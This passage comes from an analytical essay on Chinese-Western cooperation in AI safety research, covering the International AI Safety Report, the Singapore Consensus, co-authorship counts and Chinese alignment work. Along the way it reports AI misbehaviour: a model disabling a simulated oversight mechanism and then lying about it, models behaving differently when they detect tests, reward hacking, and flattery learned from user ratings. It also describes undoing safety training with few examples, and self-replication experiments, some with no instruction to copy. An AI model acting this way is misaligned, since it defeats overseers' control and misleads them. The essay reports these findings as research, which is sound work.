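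For each risk, the International AI Safety Report separates what has happened from what might. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The evidence on loss of control comes mostly from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told a model to pursue its goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. The report does not treat this as proof that deployed systems behave that way. It concludes, from evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control.

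The International AI Safety Report also marks references that come mainly from AI companies with an asterisk, and ends its discussions of risks by identifying gaps in the evidence. In Haas's terms, these practices are notions of validity, and contributors who accept them agree on how to judge evidence as well as on what the dangers are.

The Report treats disagreement among experts similarly. Some experts find human extinction from loss of control plausible, while others reply that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The Report traces the dispute to three conditions, all of which are necessary for loss of control. A system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a tendency to do so, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, such as a cloud computing platform where it could start copies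 of itself. Two experts can accept this model and still reach opposite conclusions because one of them thinks the second condition will never hold. The Report thus allows the comparison of variables that Haas suggested. Similarly, the chapter on jobs attributes differences among economists' forecasts partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people.

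However, the writers attribute these positions to "some experts" and not to contributors or countries. In the interim version, the contributors admitted that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major", without saying who disagreed about what. A reader cannot tell whether Zeng and the American contributors were on the same side of the argument about extinction. (Zeng's signature on the 2023 extinction statement is a better guide.)

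### Why the Report makes no recommendations

The rulebook requires the Report to be neutral on policy, and the 2026 conclusion describes it as "not prescriptive about what should be done". The Report is meant to give policymakers the same facts to start from, so that they can then act on their own community's values and needs.

Bengio and colleagues write in the Report that open-weight models help researchers with few resources, but that their safeguards are easier to remove. A Chinese official who wants to subsidise these models and an American official who wants to restrict them could both accept these claims. Their agreement would show shared causal beliefs and standards of evidence, but not a common policy enterprise. It would also be little evidence of shared principled beliefs, since the Report leaves values to each country. Judged by the Report alone, its contributors would be a discipline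 or profession in Haas's scheme, not an epistemic community.

The International AI Safety Report has departed from its neutrality at least once. The interim version ends with mild advice, invoking the precautionary principle to argue that there is an "urgent need" to build consensus and spend resources on the risks.

Neutrality probably makes it easier for governments to take part, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued, drawing on the experience of climate change, that a shared scientific picture is an important first step toward collective action. The US government still withdrew. A Department of Commerce official sat on the panel in July 2025, but the 2026 edition lists no American nominee, and Bengio said that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The government gave no public explanation, so outsiders don't know whether it objected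 to the content or to international agreements in general. Yet 11 of the 33 writers worked at American institutions, and they carried on without their government, as one would expect in a network that does not depend on governments. The Chinese contributors have not had to decide whether to do the same, because their government is still taking part.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, Singapore hosted more than 100 people from 11 countries at a conference on AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), published less than two weeks later, lists the technical problems that participants thought most needed work. A planning committee of eight had prepared a draft before the conference, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and 13 other research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British and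 American governments. Participants then commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the draft several times to bring out points of broad agreement. A second meeting in May 2026, with people from 13 countries, led to a new edition that July.

Chinese institutions had a larger part in the second edition, as these counts of the planners, writers and contributors show:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
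|---|---|---|
| People named | 113 | About 115 |
| At Chinese institutions | 15 | 21 |
| Of these, at technology companies | 0 | 5 |
| Chinese institutions' share of the planning or steering committee | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| Chinese institutions' share of the writing coordinators | 0 of 5 | 2 of 7 |

The company employees matter because few people from Chinese industry had signed the IDAIS statements. The 2026 contributors included employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, Huawei, ByteDance and RealAI, but nobody from DeepSeek. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta contributed both times. About 20 more of the 2025 contributors came from Singapore's universities, companies and government agencies. All the 2025 contributors took part as individuals, so an Alibaba employee's name on the 2026 list does not commit Alibaba to anything either.

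The 2025 edition divides the research into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm would be. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it to do that and verifying the result. Control means monitoring a system after its release and intervening when necessary. For an AI agent that writes software, a risk assessor might test whether it can break into other computers, a developer might train it to refuse, and an operator might monitor its commands and stop it if it tries anyway. The contributors wanted several layers of protection because any one may fail.

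By 2026, the Singapore Consensus had added a fourth area, societal resilience, on the view that prevention was failing often enough to need it. Resilience, previously a small part of control, includes quicker repair of vulnerable software and better reporting of incidents. The Consensus also gave more attention to open-weight models, and to models that can tell when someone is testing them and may behave differently as a result. A new companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. They include least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and making sure that people can interrupt it. For each principle, the report describes existing rules in jurisdictions that include the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

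Both editions leave out policy research, but a list of research priorities is already advice about where money should go. The 2026 contributors went further, grouping the research by policy area and warning that better methods would not be enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". This comes closer to a common policy enterprise than the International AI Safety Report does, but it is an easy one to join because few AI researchers anywhere oppose more funding for AI research. The contributors did not offer a shared view on who should bear the costs of safety, which would have been stronger evidence of a common enterprise.

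### Which safety research can rivals share?

The Singapore Consensus argues that competitors can share some safety research because it offers "minimal competitive edge" while serving everyone. Boeing and Airbus compete for the same customers, but they exchange safety information because a crash makes people afraid of flying in general. Similarly, the Consensus says, an AI disaster in one country would hurt developers everywhere.

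Some AI safety methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make models more capable. This limits the comparison with aircraft, since knowing why a rival's aircraft crashed does not make one's own much faster. For the details of their argument, the contributors rely on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The paper identifies four ways cooperation could backfire: it could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

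Bucknall and colleagues then checked four kinds of work against these dangers. Two came out fairly well:

- Verification, which the Venice signatories had also wanted researchers to study: a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, can concern something both sides already know about, so checking it need not reveal much. A rival could still sabotage the method, and the authors suggest developing it in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.
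- Protocols: shared procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. These mostly write down what everyone already knows, although states sometimes bend international standards to favour their own companies.

Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations seemed harder. Computing resources for safety experiments can also be used to build dangerous systems, and testing whether a model could help someone make a nuclear or biological weapon may require knowledge that no government wants to give a rival. Sharing in sensitive fields has a precedent, however. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

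The Singapore contributors went further than their source, Bucknall and colleagues. They named "risk evaluations" as a promising area alongside verification and risk-management standards, whereas Bucknall and colleagues had rated evaluations as more difficult, though without saying that rivals should avoid them. In 2025, the contributors described areas of mutual interest as those where developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. The second edition, in 2026, made a weaker claim that is easier to defend. It described these areas as those where collaborating has "minimal downside risks", and it set aside sensitive intellectual property.

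The paper by Bucknall and colleagues has 22 authors, none of whom worked at a Chinese institution. In these documents, then, Western researchers made the best-developed case for cooperating with China on AI safety, and they made it to other Western researchers. It deals mainly with what a leading country can safely share. Chinese contributors to the Consensus accepted the conclusion, but researchers at a company that cannot freely buy American chips might well have started with different worries.

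### Joint agreement or a Western framing?

Much of the evidence suggests that Westerners wrote these texts and others accepted them. A Canadian professor chairs the International AI Safety Report, staff in London and Montreal run its secretariat, and 32 of its 33 writers in 2026 were at Western institutions or independent. The 2025 Singapore Consensus took its three-part structure partly from that Report. Of the 13 other agendas it used, only two came from teams led from China: a survey of alignment research by Ji Jiaming and colleagues at Peking University, and a review of trustworthy AI by researchers at the retailer JD.com.

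The two documents aren't independent either, so a view that appears in both because the same people worked on them should be counted only once. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann helped write both editions of the Consensus and also worked on the 2026 Report. Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin had roles in both projects throughout.

Changes made after comments would be the best evidence of real negotiation, but there is little record of them. The interim version of the Report has a page headed "Differing views", where panel members could register objections. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland did so, calling the tone "excessively negative" and warning that it might convince policymakers that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. Seoighe also asked for more on education, democracy and human rights. Zeng Yi had the same opportunity but recorded no objection, which suggests that Zeng could accept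 the text without necessarily agreeing with it. The contents list of the 2026 edition has no such page, and neither edition of the Consensus has a place for dissent, so a lack of objections there is even weaker evidence of agreement.

One large change did follow what the 2026 edition calls "extensive consultation". The report narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities and left broader questions to others, including a United Nations panel of 40 experts. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the panel took office in February 2026. The 2026 edition therefore has no section on the "AI divide", the unequal access to AI's benefits around the world, although Bengio wrote in 2024 that the next report should say more about it. In a foreword to the same edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and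 the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential too. The report dropped the subject many poorer countries care about most, although half the seats on the body that advised on it are outside the West.

The narrower scope favoured researchers worried about frontier AI, some of the most prominent of whom are Chinese. It was not simply a victory for the West, because it also removed bias, privacy and copyright, which have many champions in Europe and America. Yao, who had signed the Oxford statement seven months earlier, called the interim version "timely and authoritative", according to DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. At least Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin shared the Report's main concerns, rather than accepting them as foreign ideas in order to take part. Younger Chinese researchers are reading the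 Report as well. Liu and Yuan (2026), in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, introduce a commentary from Fudan University on whether the world has become safer since the previous edition.

The second Singapore Consensus is the strongest case for joint authorship. One of its three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, worked at Concordia AI, and its section on models that recognise tests cites Fudan researchers' work on "evaluation faking". By then, Chinese institutions were contributing evidence and wording as well as signatures. How much they influenced the changes between editions remains uncertain, because the contributors attribute those changes to the rise in incidents and new model abilities, both of which Western researchers had noticed.

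The organisers could clear up much of this by publishing reviewers' comments together with the authors' replies, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Anyone can see which government or scientist asked for a change to an IPCC report and whether the authors made it. Neither the Report nor the Consensus comes with such a record.

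## Papers written jointly by Chinese and Western authors

A research paper is a clearer record of collaboration than an assessment with a hundred contributors, because its authors had to choose each other and agree on a method. Databases list where each author worked, so researchers can count papers with both Chinese and Western authors once they have decided which papers are about AI safety. Most published counts cover only China and the United States.

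### What the counts show

In an April 2025 paper, Bucknall and colleagues found that China passed the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety authors and stayed ahead afterward. They used data from *CAT*, which Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory runs to track AI research by country, and excluded 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years were incomplete. They also found that a clear majority of American safety papers had no foreign author.

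China ranks first as a source of foreign co-authors for American researchers partly because it produces so many papers. According to ETO's *AI safety*, a page in its Research Almanac, researchers at Chinese institutions contributed to 6,772 safety articles in English between 2019 and 2024, nearly three times the 2,471 that researchers at British institutions contributed to.

The Almanac has two recent editions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* summarised the earlier one, which found that safety made up about 2 per cent of all AI research.

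| | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles in English | About 45,000 | About 56,000 |
| With an author at an American institution | 30% | 21% |
| With an author at a Chinese institution | 12% | 12% |
| American share of the most-cited tenth | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share of the most-cited tenth | 18% | 16% |

(The newer total is calculated from the country counts and shares.) The sharp drop in the American share is probably due to more accurate data on where authors work, which ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions. In the older edition, 30 per cent of 45,000 articles is 13,500, more than the 11,829 American articles in the newer one, even though the newer edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, a much busier year. Comparing the two editions therefore does not give a reliable trend. Within the newer edition, Chinese output grew 365 per cent and American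 output 66 per cent.

ETO deliberately defines safety broadly. It counts research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This includes papers on driverless cars that misread signs in fog, bias in credit scoring, alignment, and keeping systems under control. Policy research usually doesn't qualify, and neither do research agendas, so the Singapore Consensus would be left out.

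To apply the definition, ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote rules based on keywords and other clues to label many more. They kept a rule only if at least 74 per cent of the articles it picked out were about safety. They then used these rough labels to train a classifier, which sorted the whole English-language collection. ETO calls the results estimates and warns that someone who defines safety more narrowly may be thinking of a different body of research.

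The Almanac's other large omission is papers published solely in Chinese. Chinese policies have made it hard for ETO to obtain Chinese publication data, so the Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract, according to ETO's *Documentation*. The number of missing papers can't be determined from the Almanac. Few of them are likely to have American co-authors, so leaving them out makes Chinese researchers look more connected to the United States than they are.

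The results differ when AI safety is defined more narrowly. In research on AI bias, which ETO counts as safety, China is only the fourth most frequent partner of the United States. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 29 joint papers with Britain, 17 with Canada, 14 with Germany and 13 with China. Chinese institutions publish little on general questions of fairness, so Americans who study these questions have few potential partners in China.

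By contrast, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts only work on frontier AI and misalignment. A language model classified the 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, using their titles and abstracts, and labelled 2,328 of them, about 4 per cent, as safety research. The study has no figures by country, but it does record which safety papers had a tie to an organisation or funder on its list of those working on safety. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a tie, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. Most people writing safety papers now seem to come from outside the circle that Ahmed and colleagues described, so a joint safety paper need not connect anyone to it.

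The magazine WIRED counted joint papers on all AI subjects at NeurIPS, one of the three conferences. In 2024, 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0 per cent) had authors in both the United States and China. In 2025, 141 of 5,290 did (2.7 per cent).

### When is a count high?

Whether 141 papers is a lot depends on how many one would expect. A common approach compares the actual number of joint papers with the number that chance would produce:

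R = (joint papers × all papers) / (US papers × Chinese papers)

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 papers, 300 have American authors, 120 have Chinese authors and 20 have both. Chinese authors appear on 12 per cent of all papers, so if nationality made no difference to who works with whom, they would also appear on 12 per cent of the 300 American papers, or 36. The actual number is 20, so the ratio of actual to expected joint papers is R = (20 × 1,000) / (300 × 120), or about 0.56. *Evolving scientific collaboration among EU member states, candidate countries and global partners* (2026) uses a similar ratio, in which 1.0 means random mixing and anything lower means weaker ties than expected.

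The same 20 papers are 17 per cent of the Chinese total but only 7 per cent of the American one. A writer could quote the first figure to show that the two countries depend on each other, or the second to show that they have drifted apart. The main advantage of R is that it treats both countries alike. But the difference between the percentages is also real. A Chinese researcher in this field is much more likely to have worked with Americans than an American is to have worked with Chinese researchers, so American research habits would have more opportunity to spread to China than Chinese ones to America.

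For NeurIPS, a rough answer is possible without national totals. If joint papers are 2.7 per cent of all papers there, R is below 1 when each country's share exceeds about 16 per cent, because 0.163 × 0.163 is about 0.027. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025. Both countries' shares are almost certainly well above 16 per cent, so the 141 joint papers are fewer than would be expected by chance.

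ETO's figures allow a similar estimate for safety. Of roughly 56,000 articles between 2019 and 2024, 11,829 were American and 6,772 Chinese, so random pairing would produce about 1,400 joint articles. The expected number is probably somewhat higher, because ETO's total includes articles with no recorded country. The Almanac does not give the actual number of joint articles, so R remains unknown until someone obtains that count.

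Random pairing is a crude benchmark, though. Researchers usually write with people who work nearby, speak their language and share their funding, so nearly any two countries will score below 1 on this formula. They also need a common subject. If most Chinese safety papers were about robustness and most American ones about interpretability, the two groups would have little reason to write together, even if they got on well. Missing papers also distort the result. Adding 60 Chinese-language papers without American authors to the invented field lowers R from 0.56 to 0.39, even though the number of joint papers stays the same.

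One remedy is to count only international papers. *An empirical review of the different variants of the Probabilistic Affinity Index* (Chinchilla-Rodríguez, Bu and colleagues, 2020) describes this version of the ratio along with several others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 invented papers are international, and 60 of those have American authors and 30 have Chinese ones. The 20 joint papers now give R = (20 × 100) / (60 × 30), or about 1.11. American and Chinese researchers write together less than expected when the ratio counts all papers, but slightly more than expected when it counts only international ones.

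*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) used nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 to build a network of countries for each year. It compared each network with 500 random versions in which every country kept, on average, its number of foreign partners and its number of joint papers, so that papers written within one country would not bias the result. China and the United States have written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries since 2008, but still fewer than the random networks predicted, and the gap became more significant over time.

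Reports on the subject can seem contradictory because the number of joint papers rose while their share of the two countries' research fell. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, found that joint American and Chinese AI papers had quintupled since 2010, to 9,660 in 2021. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) used ETO's count of more than 46,000 joint papers in a decade to argue that the two countries were not locked in a tech war. Both are right about the number of papers, but neither figure measures their share. Growth in the number had also slowed by 2021, when ETO found an increase of only about 3 per cent.

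Gallo and colleagues found that Western countries differed in how their AI collaboration with China changed. Over the two decades to 2021, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands and Canada moved closer to both. A count limited to American and Chinese authors therefore misses some of the countries where joint work with China strengthened. The results cover all of AI and stop before the first IDAIS meeting, so they can't show whether safety researchers behave differently.

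### Who leads, and what connects the authors

Readers cannot tell from a count of joint papers why two people wrote one together. Chinchilla-Rodríguez and colleagues quote an old example in which scientists from country A go to country B for their doctorates and publish with their supervisors. B becomes A's most important partner, although the two countries' research communities may otherwise have little contact. Visiting posts can have a similar effect. ETO assigns an article to every country in which an author lists an institution, so one visitor who lists both a home and a host university could be enough to make an article international.

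Counting by institution also hides the ties of the many researchers who have emigrated. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) write in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that researchers from China have long been among the largest contributors to leading AI research at American companies and universities.

The best-known joint paper on alignment or frontier risk is probably *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024), a policy article in *Science*. Four of its 25 authors worked at Chinese institutions, including Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, who regularly signed the IDAIS statements. The article first appeared online a week before the Oxford statement and, like that statement, called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. It came from the same circle, so it adds little to the evidence from IDAIS. Yao, Zhang and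 Xue also had long-standing American ties. Yao had been a professor at Princeton, Zhang had been an executive at Microsoft, and Xue had earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

Researchers at Peking University led the alignment survey by Ji Jiaming and colleagues, which the Singapore organisers used. They were its first and senior authors, and their co-authors included researchers at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California. Some of the co-authors here also had earlier ties. Yang Yaodong, one of the senior authors, had studied for a doctorate in London and had already published with Stephen McAleer, the co-author at Carnegie Mellon, on how several AI systems learn to play against each other. The two moved into alignment after they began working together, so their shared interest in safety was at least as much a result of the collaboration as a cause of it.

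*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a more ordinary piece of technical work. The first author was a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the co-authors included researchers at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They showed that a hundred harmful examples and an hour on one graphics processor were enough to undo the safety training of open-weight models, both Chinese and American. They evidently agreed on what the danger was and on what would count as evidence of it. This agreement is closer to Haas's shared causal beliefs and notions of validity than anything a count of joint papers can show, although it concerns one narrow problem.

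Sometimes a company connects the Chinese and Western authors. *PromptBench* by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tests whether small changes to a prompt, such as typing errors, make language models fail. It came from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, with co-authors at Chinese universities and at Duke and Carnegie Mellon. Microsoft set up the laboratory in 1998, and ChinaTalk's *AI's Regulatory Future* describes Microsoft's arrival as one of the first big interactions between China and the United States in AI. The laboratory's papers are awkward to classify because ETO lists Microsoft as an American organisation, so a paper by a Chinese student and a Microsoft researcher who work in the same building in Beijing may count as international.

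*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI R&D* by Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues (2025) is the clearest case of a shared policy aim. The first author, Joshua Clymer, is at Redwood Research, an American non-profit, and the co-authors include Pan Xudong and Yang Min of Fudan and researchers at Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They recommend four precautions for developers whose AI systems do much of the work of building new ones. One is to tell their own governments quickly if this work creates potentially catastrophic risks. Some of the authors had help finding each other, as the list also includes Heide and McGurk of the Safe AI Forum and a member of Concordia AI.

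Joint reports on AI governance depend on intermediaries even more. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li in China Focus, names two reports that Concordia AI produced with the Carnegie Endowment. But one of them, on scientific assessments of AI risk, has 24 authors, and only Kwan Yee Ng is from Concordia AI. Li argues that cooperation on AI governance research has intensified since Washington turned away from AI safety in 2025, and gives three reasons: both countries face the same technical risks, no mature international body exists to assess them, and former colleagues keep in touch wherever they go. Li's evidence of growth is a list of institutions and meetings rather than a count of papers, so it is stronger evidence that cooperation survived than that it grew.

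Five papers are too few to generalize from, but in at least four of them an earlier tie, a company or an intermediary helps explain how the authors came together. Haas expected transnational communities to grow through such personal contact, so these links do not count against membership. They do make it harder to say that a belief in AI risk holds these people together. Ambition may also explain the collaborations. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) reports an advantage that would give researchers a career reason to work across the Pacific.

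### The security objection

Many people in Washington object to such papers. AI has military as well as civilian uses, and they worry that an American who helps a Chinese colleague understand AI systems may be helping the Chinese army use them. The Christian Science Monitor's *In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China* described this worry as early as 2019. From 2018 to 2022 the American government investigated Chinese researchers at American institutions under a programme called the China Initiative, and in March 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions.

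Safety research can also make AI more capable, because many of its methods have other uses. To find out the worst a model can do, evaluators have to get its best performance, and the techniques they use can later become product features. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to create that ability a way to measure progress.

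Some Chinese institutions that work on AI governance are close to the state, and Li writes that Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese colleague's position is independent analysis or official messaging. This question matters more for a paper that recommends policies than for *Shadow Alignment*, whose results anyone with the models can check.

Bucknall and colleagues reply that the danger depends on what the research is about. Their full ratings of the four areas were:

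| Area | Advances dangerous abilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

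None of the scores is above moderate, and a sceptic might attribute this to the people who assigned them. Two of the authors, Siddiqui and McGurk, worked for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in such cooperation. The ratings are also the authors' judgements, not measurements. But readers can check the reasoning behind them, much of which concerns differences within an area. For example, joint tests of a model's hacking skill might require sharing secrets, while tests of whether it spreads false or biased claims do not.

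In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment drew a similar line, arguing that American and Chinese experts could discuss how to organise red-teaming but should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive information, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Existing rules are less precise. Universities typically ask researchers to check a foreign partner against sanctions lists and their subject against export controls, and Bucknall and colleagues complain that few of these tools account for the specifics of a technology.

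Few published safety papers cover the most sensitive subjects, though some such work surely goes unpublished because it is sensitive. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference study, 55 were about testing for dangerous capabilities and three were about biological risk. A ban on all joint safety papers would therefore mostly stop research on less sensitive subjects.

But Bucknall and colleagues did not rate interpretability or alignment training, which together account for 1,114 of the conference papers, nearly half. Alignment training is a difficult case because it also makes models more useful, including to an army. However, *Shadow Alignment* made its attack public, and a paper by Americans alone would have taught Chinese readers just as much. Joint work adds whatever the authors share before they publish, such as unfinished ideas, practical know-how and access to each other's computers,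 and a university worried about security should look at those exchanges.

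## AI safety research at Chinese institutions

Chinese researchers do much more AI safety work at home than they did three years ago. This work is a better guide than their joint papers to whether they study the same problems as Western researchers and would accept the same results as evidence.

### How many papers, and from whom

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the database includes preprints and published papers on large models or AI systems built for scientific research, provided they have a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". It excludes studies of smaller models, even relevant ones, and work on security in the narrow sense, such as preventing model theft. Concordia found fewer than 15 papers a month in early 2024, whereas ETO, which defines safety far more broadly,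 counted an average of about 94 Chinese articles a month between 2019 and 2024.

| Period | Chinese frontier safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from spring 2023 (average) | 6 |
| Six months to spring 2024 (average) | Nearly 15 |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The last two figures come from Concordia's July 2026 report, which EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) summarises. Each covers a single month, and April 2026 may have been unusually busy, but output has grown roughly ninefold in three years. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the notes to a podcast, gives a rise of more than tenfold, from "a couple" of papers a month in 2023, but Concordia's average for that year was already six. Some of the growth probably reflects a change of tools rather than of interests, since a researcher who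 tested defences on a small model in 2023 would be counted in 2026 if they ran the same tests on a large one.

Concordia identifies the main research groups by looking at the last two or three names on each paper, usually the senior people who guided it. A group qualifies if one of those people has at least three frontier safety papers. Eleven groups qualified in May 2024, including teams at Tsinghua, Peking University, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. By July 2026 there were 28, 20 of them at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory alone had contributed to about one paper in ten. Two of the 2024 groups were only loosely Chinese. One was Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, which ETO would count as American, and the other belonged to ByteDance, whose relevant researchers were based in the United States.

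Universities dominate AI safety research in China partly because researchers have few other places to work. In a ChinaTalk essay described by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino writes that independent researchers there have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs available. Foreign non-profits can't easily provide funding or jobs, since they must register an office or work through a Chinese partner. In the West, by contrast, much of the field's early growth was due to donors and small charities.

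Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, visited China in July 2026 and asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe over lunch. He also asked whether they read *AI 2027*, a scenario popular in Western safety circles. The professor said no to both, called the scenario "too political", and asked whether Americans really did that. This is one conversation with an unnamed professor, but it is consistent with Chinese researchers sharing the technical beliefs of the community Ahmed and colleagues studied without sharing its habits or philosophy.

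### Peking University and the alignment survey

In October 2023, in the same week as the first IDAIS statement, Ji Jiaming and colleagues at Peking University posted *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*. They organised the field around four principles:

- Robustness: a system behaves as intended even in unfamiliar situations or under attack.
- Interpretability: people can understand the reasoning inside it.
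- Controllability: people can direct it, and correct it when it goes wrong.
- Ethicality: it respects the norms and values of society.

Ji and colleagues divide the research that serves these principles into forward alignment, which means training a system to behave well, and backward alignment, which means checking whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly. The two form a cycle. For example, developers might train a chatbot on people's ratings, discover in testing that it flatters users because flattery earns high ratings, and use that discovery to design the next round of training.

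Much of the survey's vocabulary came from American and British researchers. The survey covers reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns the wrong goal from good examples. In a well-known Western experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. The survey also covers deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only because it is being trained or watched. The four principles are mostly a new arrangement of this literature rather than a rival theory.

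The survey was only partly a Chinese product. It had Western co-authors and authors at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and three other authors, Brian Tse, Kwan Yee Ng and Duan Yawen, work at Concordia AI. On its own, the survey shows that researchers in Beijing had read the Western literature closely and thought it worth teaching.

The group's experiments are better evidence of conviction. In a 2023 method called Safe RLHF, its researchers tackled a weakness in training on people's ratings. A single score mixes up two things, since a detailed answer to a dangerous question is helpful and harmful at once. They therefore collected separate ratings and trained the model to solve

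maximise R(θ), subject to C(θ) ≤ d

where θ stands for the model's adjustable settings, R is how helpful its answers are on average, C is how harmful they are, and d is the most harm the developer will accept. If the answers exceed the limit, the training gives more weight to avoiding harm. Once they are back within it, helpfulness counts for more again.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), Ji and colleagues asked why safety training is so easy to undo. They trained models on safe examples and then on a few unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples lost their good behaviour faster, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The researchers compared this to a spring that pulls back harder the further it is stretched. They showed mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions, if the original training data are k times larger than the safety data, further training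 reduces the model's fit to the safety data about k times as fast as its fit to the original data. The ratio k is large because developers use far more data in the original training than in safety training.

The result matters for open-weight models, including those from Chinese companies, because anyone can retrain them. The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, an international body, so reviewers outside China evidently accepted the evidence. That year, Ji and colleagues also worked on training models to notice and report deception in their own reasoning, which suggests that they consider deceptive alignment a real danger.

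Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes a defence from the South China University of Technology against attackers who retrain a model to answer dangerous questions. The defence teaches the model to respond to such questions with something harmless and irrelevant, such as instructions for making coffee. Retraining the model to answer them then damages its general ability to follow instructions.

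### Fudan University's copying experiments

One of the Beijing red lines of March 2024 forbids AI systems that can copy themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. That December, Pan Xudong, Yang Min and two colleagues at Fudan University released a paper titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*.

They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. Each model ran inside software that let it plan and issue commands on a computer, and the researchers told it to replicate itself. They counted a trial as a success only if a separate, working copy was running at the end. In ten trials each, Llama succeeded five times and Qwen nine.

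In a second paper, from March 2025, Pan and colleagues tested more AI systems and reported that 11 of 32 could copy themselves, including one with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. More capable models tended to do better. The researchers also described cases in which a system copied itself without being explicitly told to.

These findings conflicted with those of the Western developers OpenAI and Google, which had tested much stronger models and rated them at the lowest risk level for self-replication. Pan and colleagues, who said they had followed the companies' methods, concluded that the companies had underestimated the danger.

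A better explanation is that the two sides were measuring different things. The Fudan models had access to their own files on an undefended machine. To escape from a company, a system would have to get its files past the company's security, find and pay for computers to run on, and keep running while people tried to shut it down. Earlier tests by Google DeepMind had included some of these harder steps. In April 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which divides the problem into obtaining resources, getting the model's files out, setting up a copy and keeping it running. *RepliBench* reported that leading models could do many of the tasks involved but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. The Fudan test roughly covers only the third part, setting up a copy.

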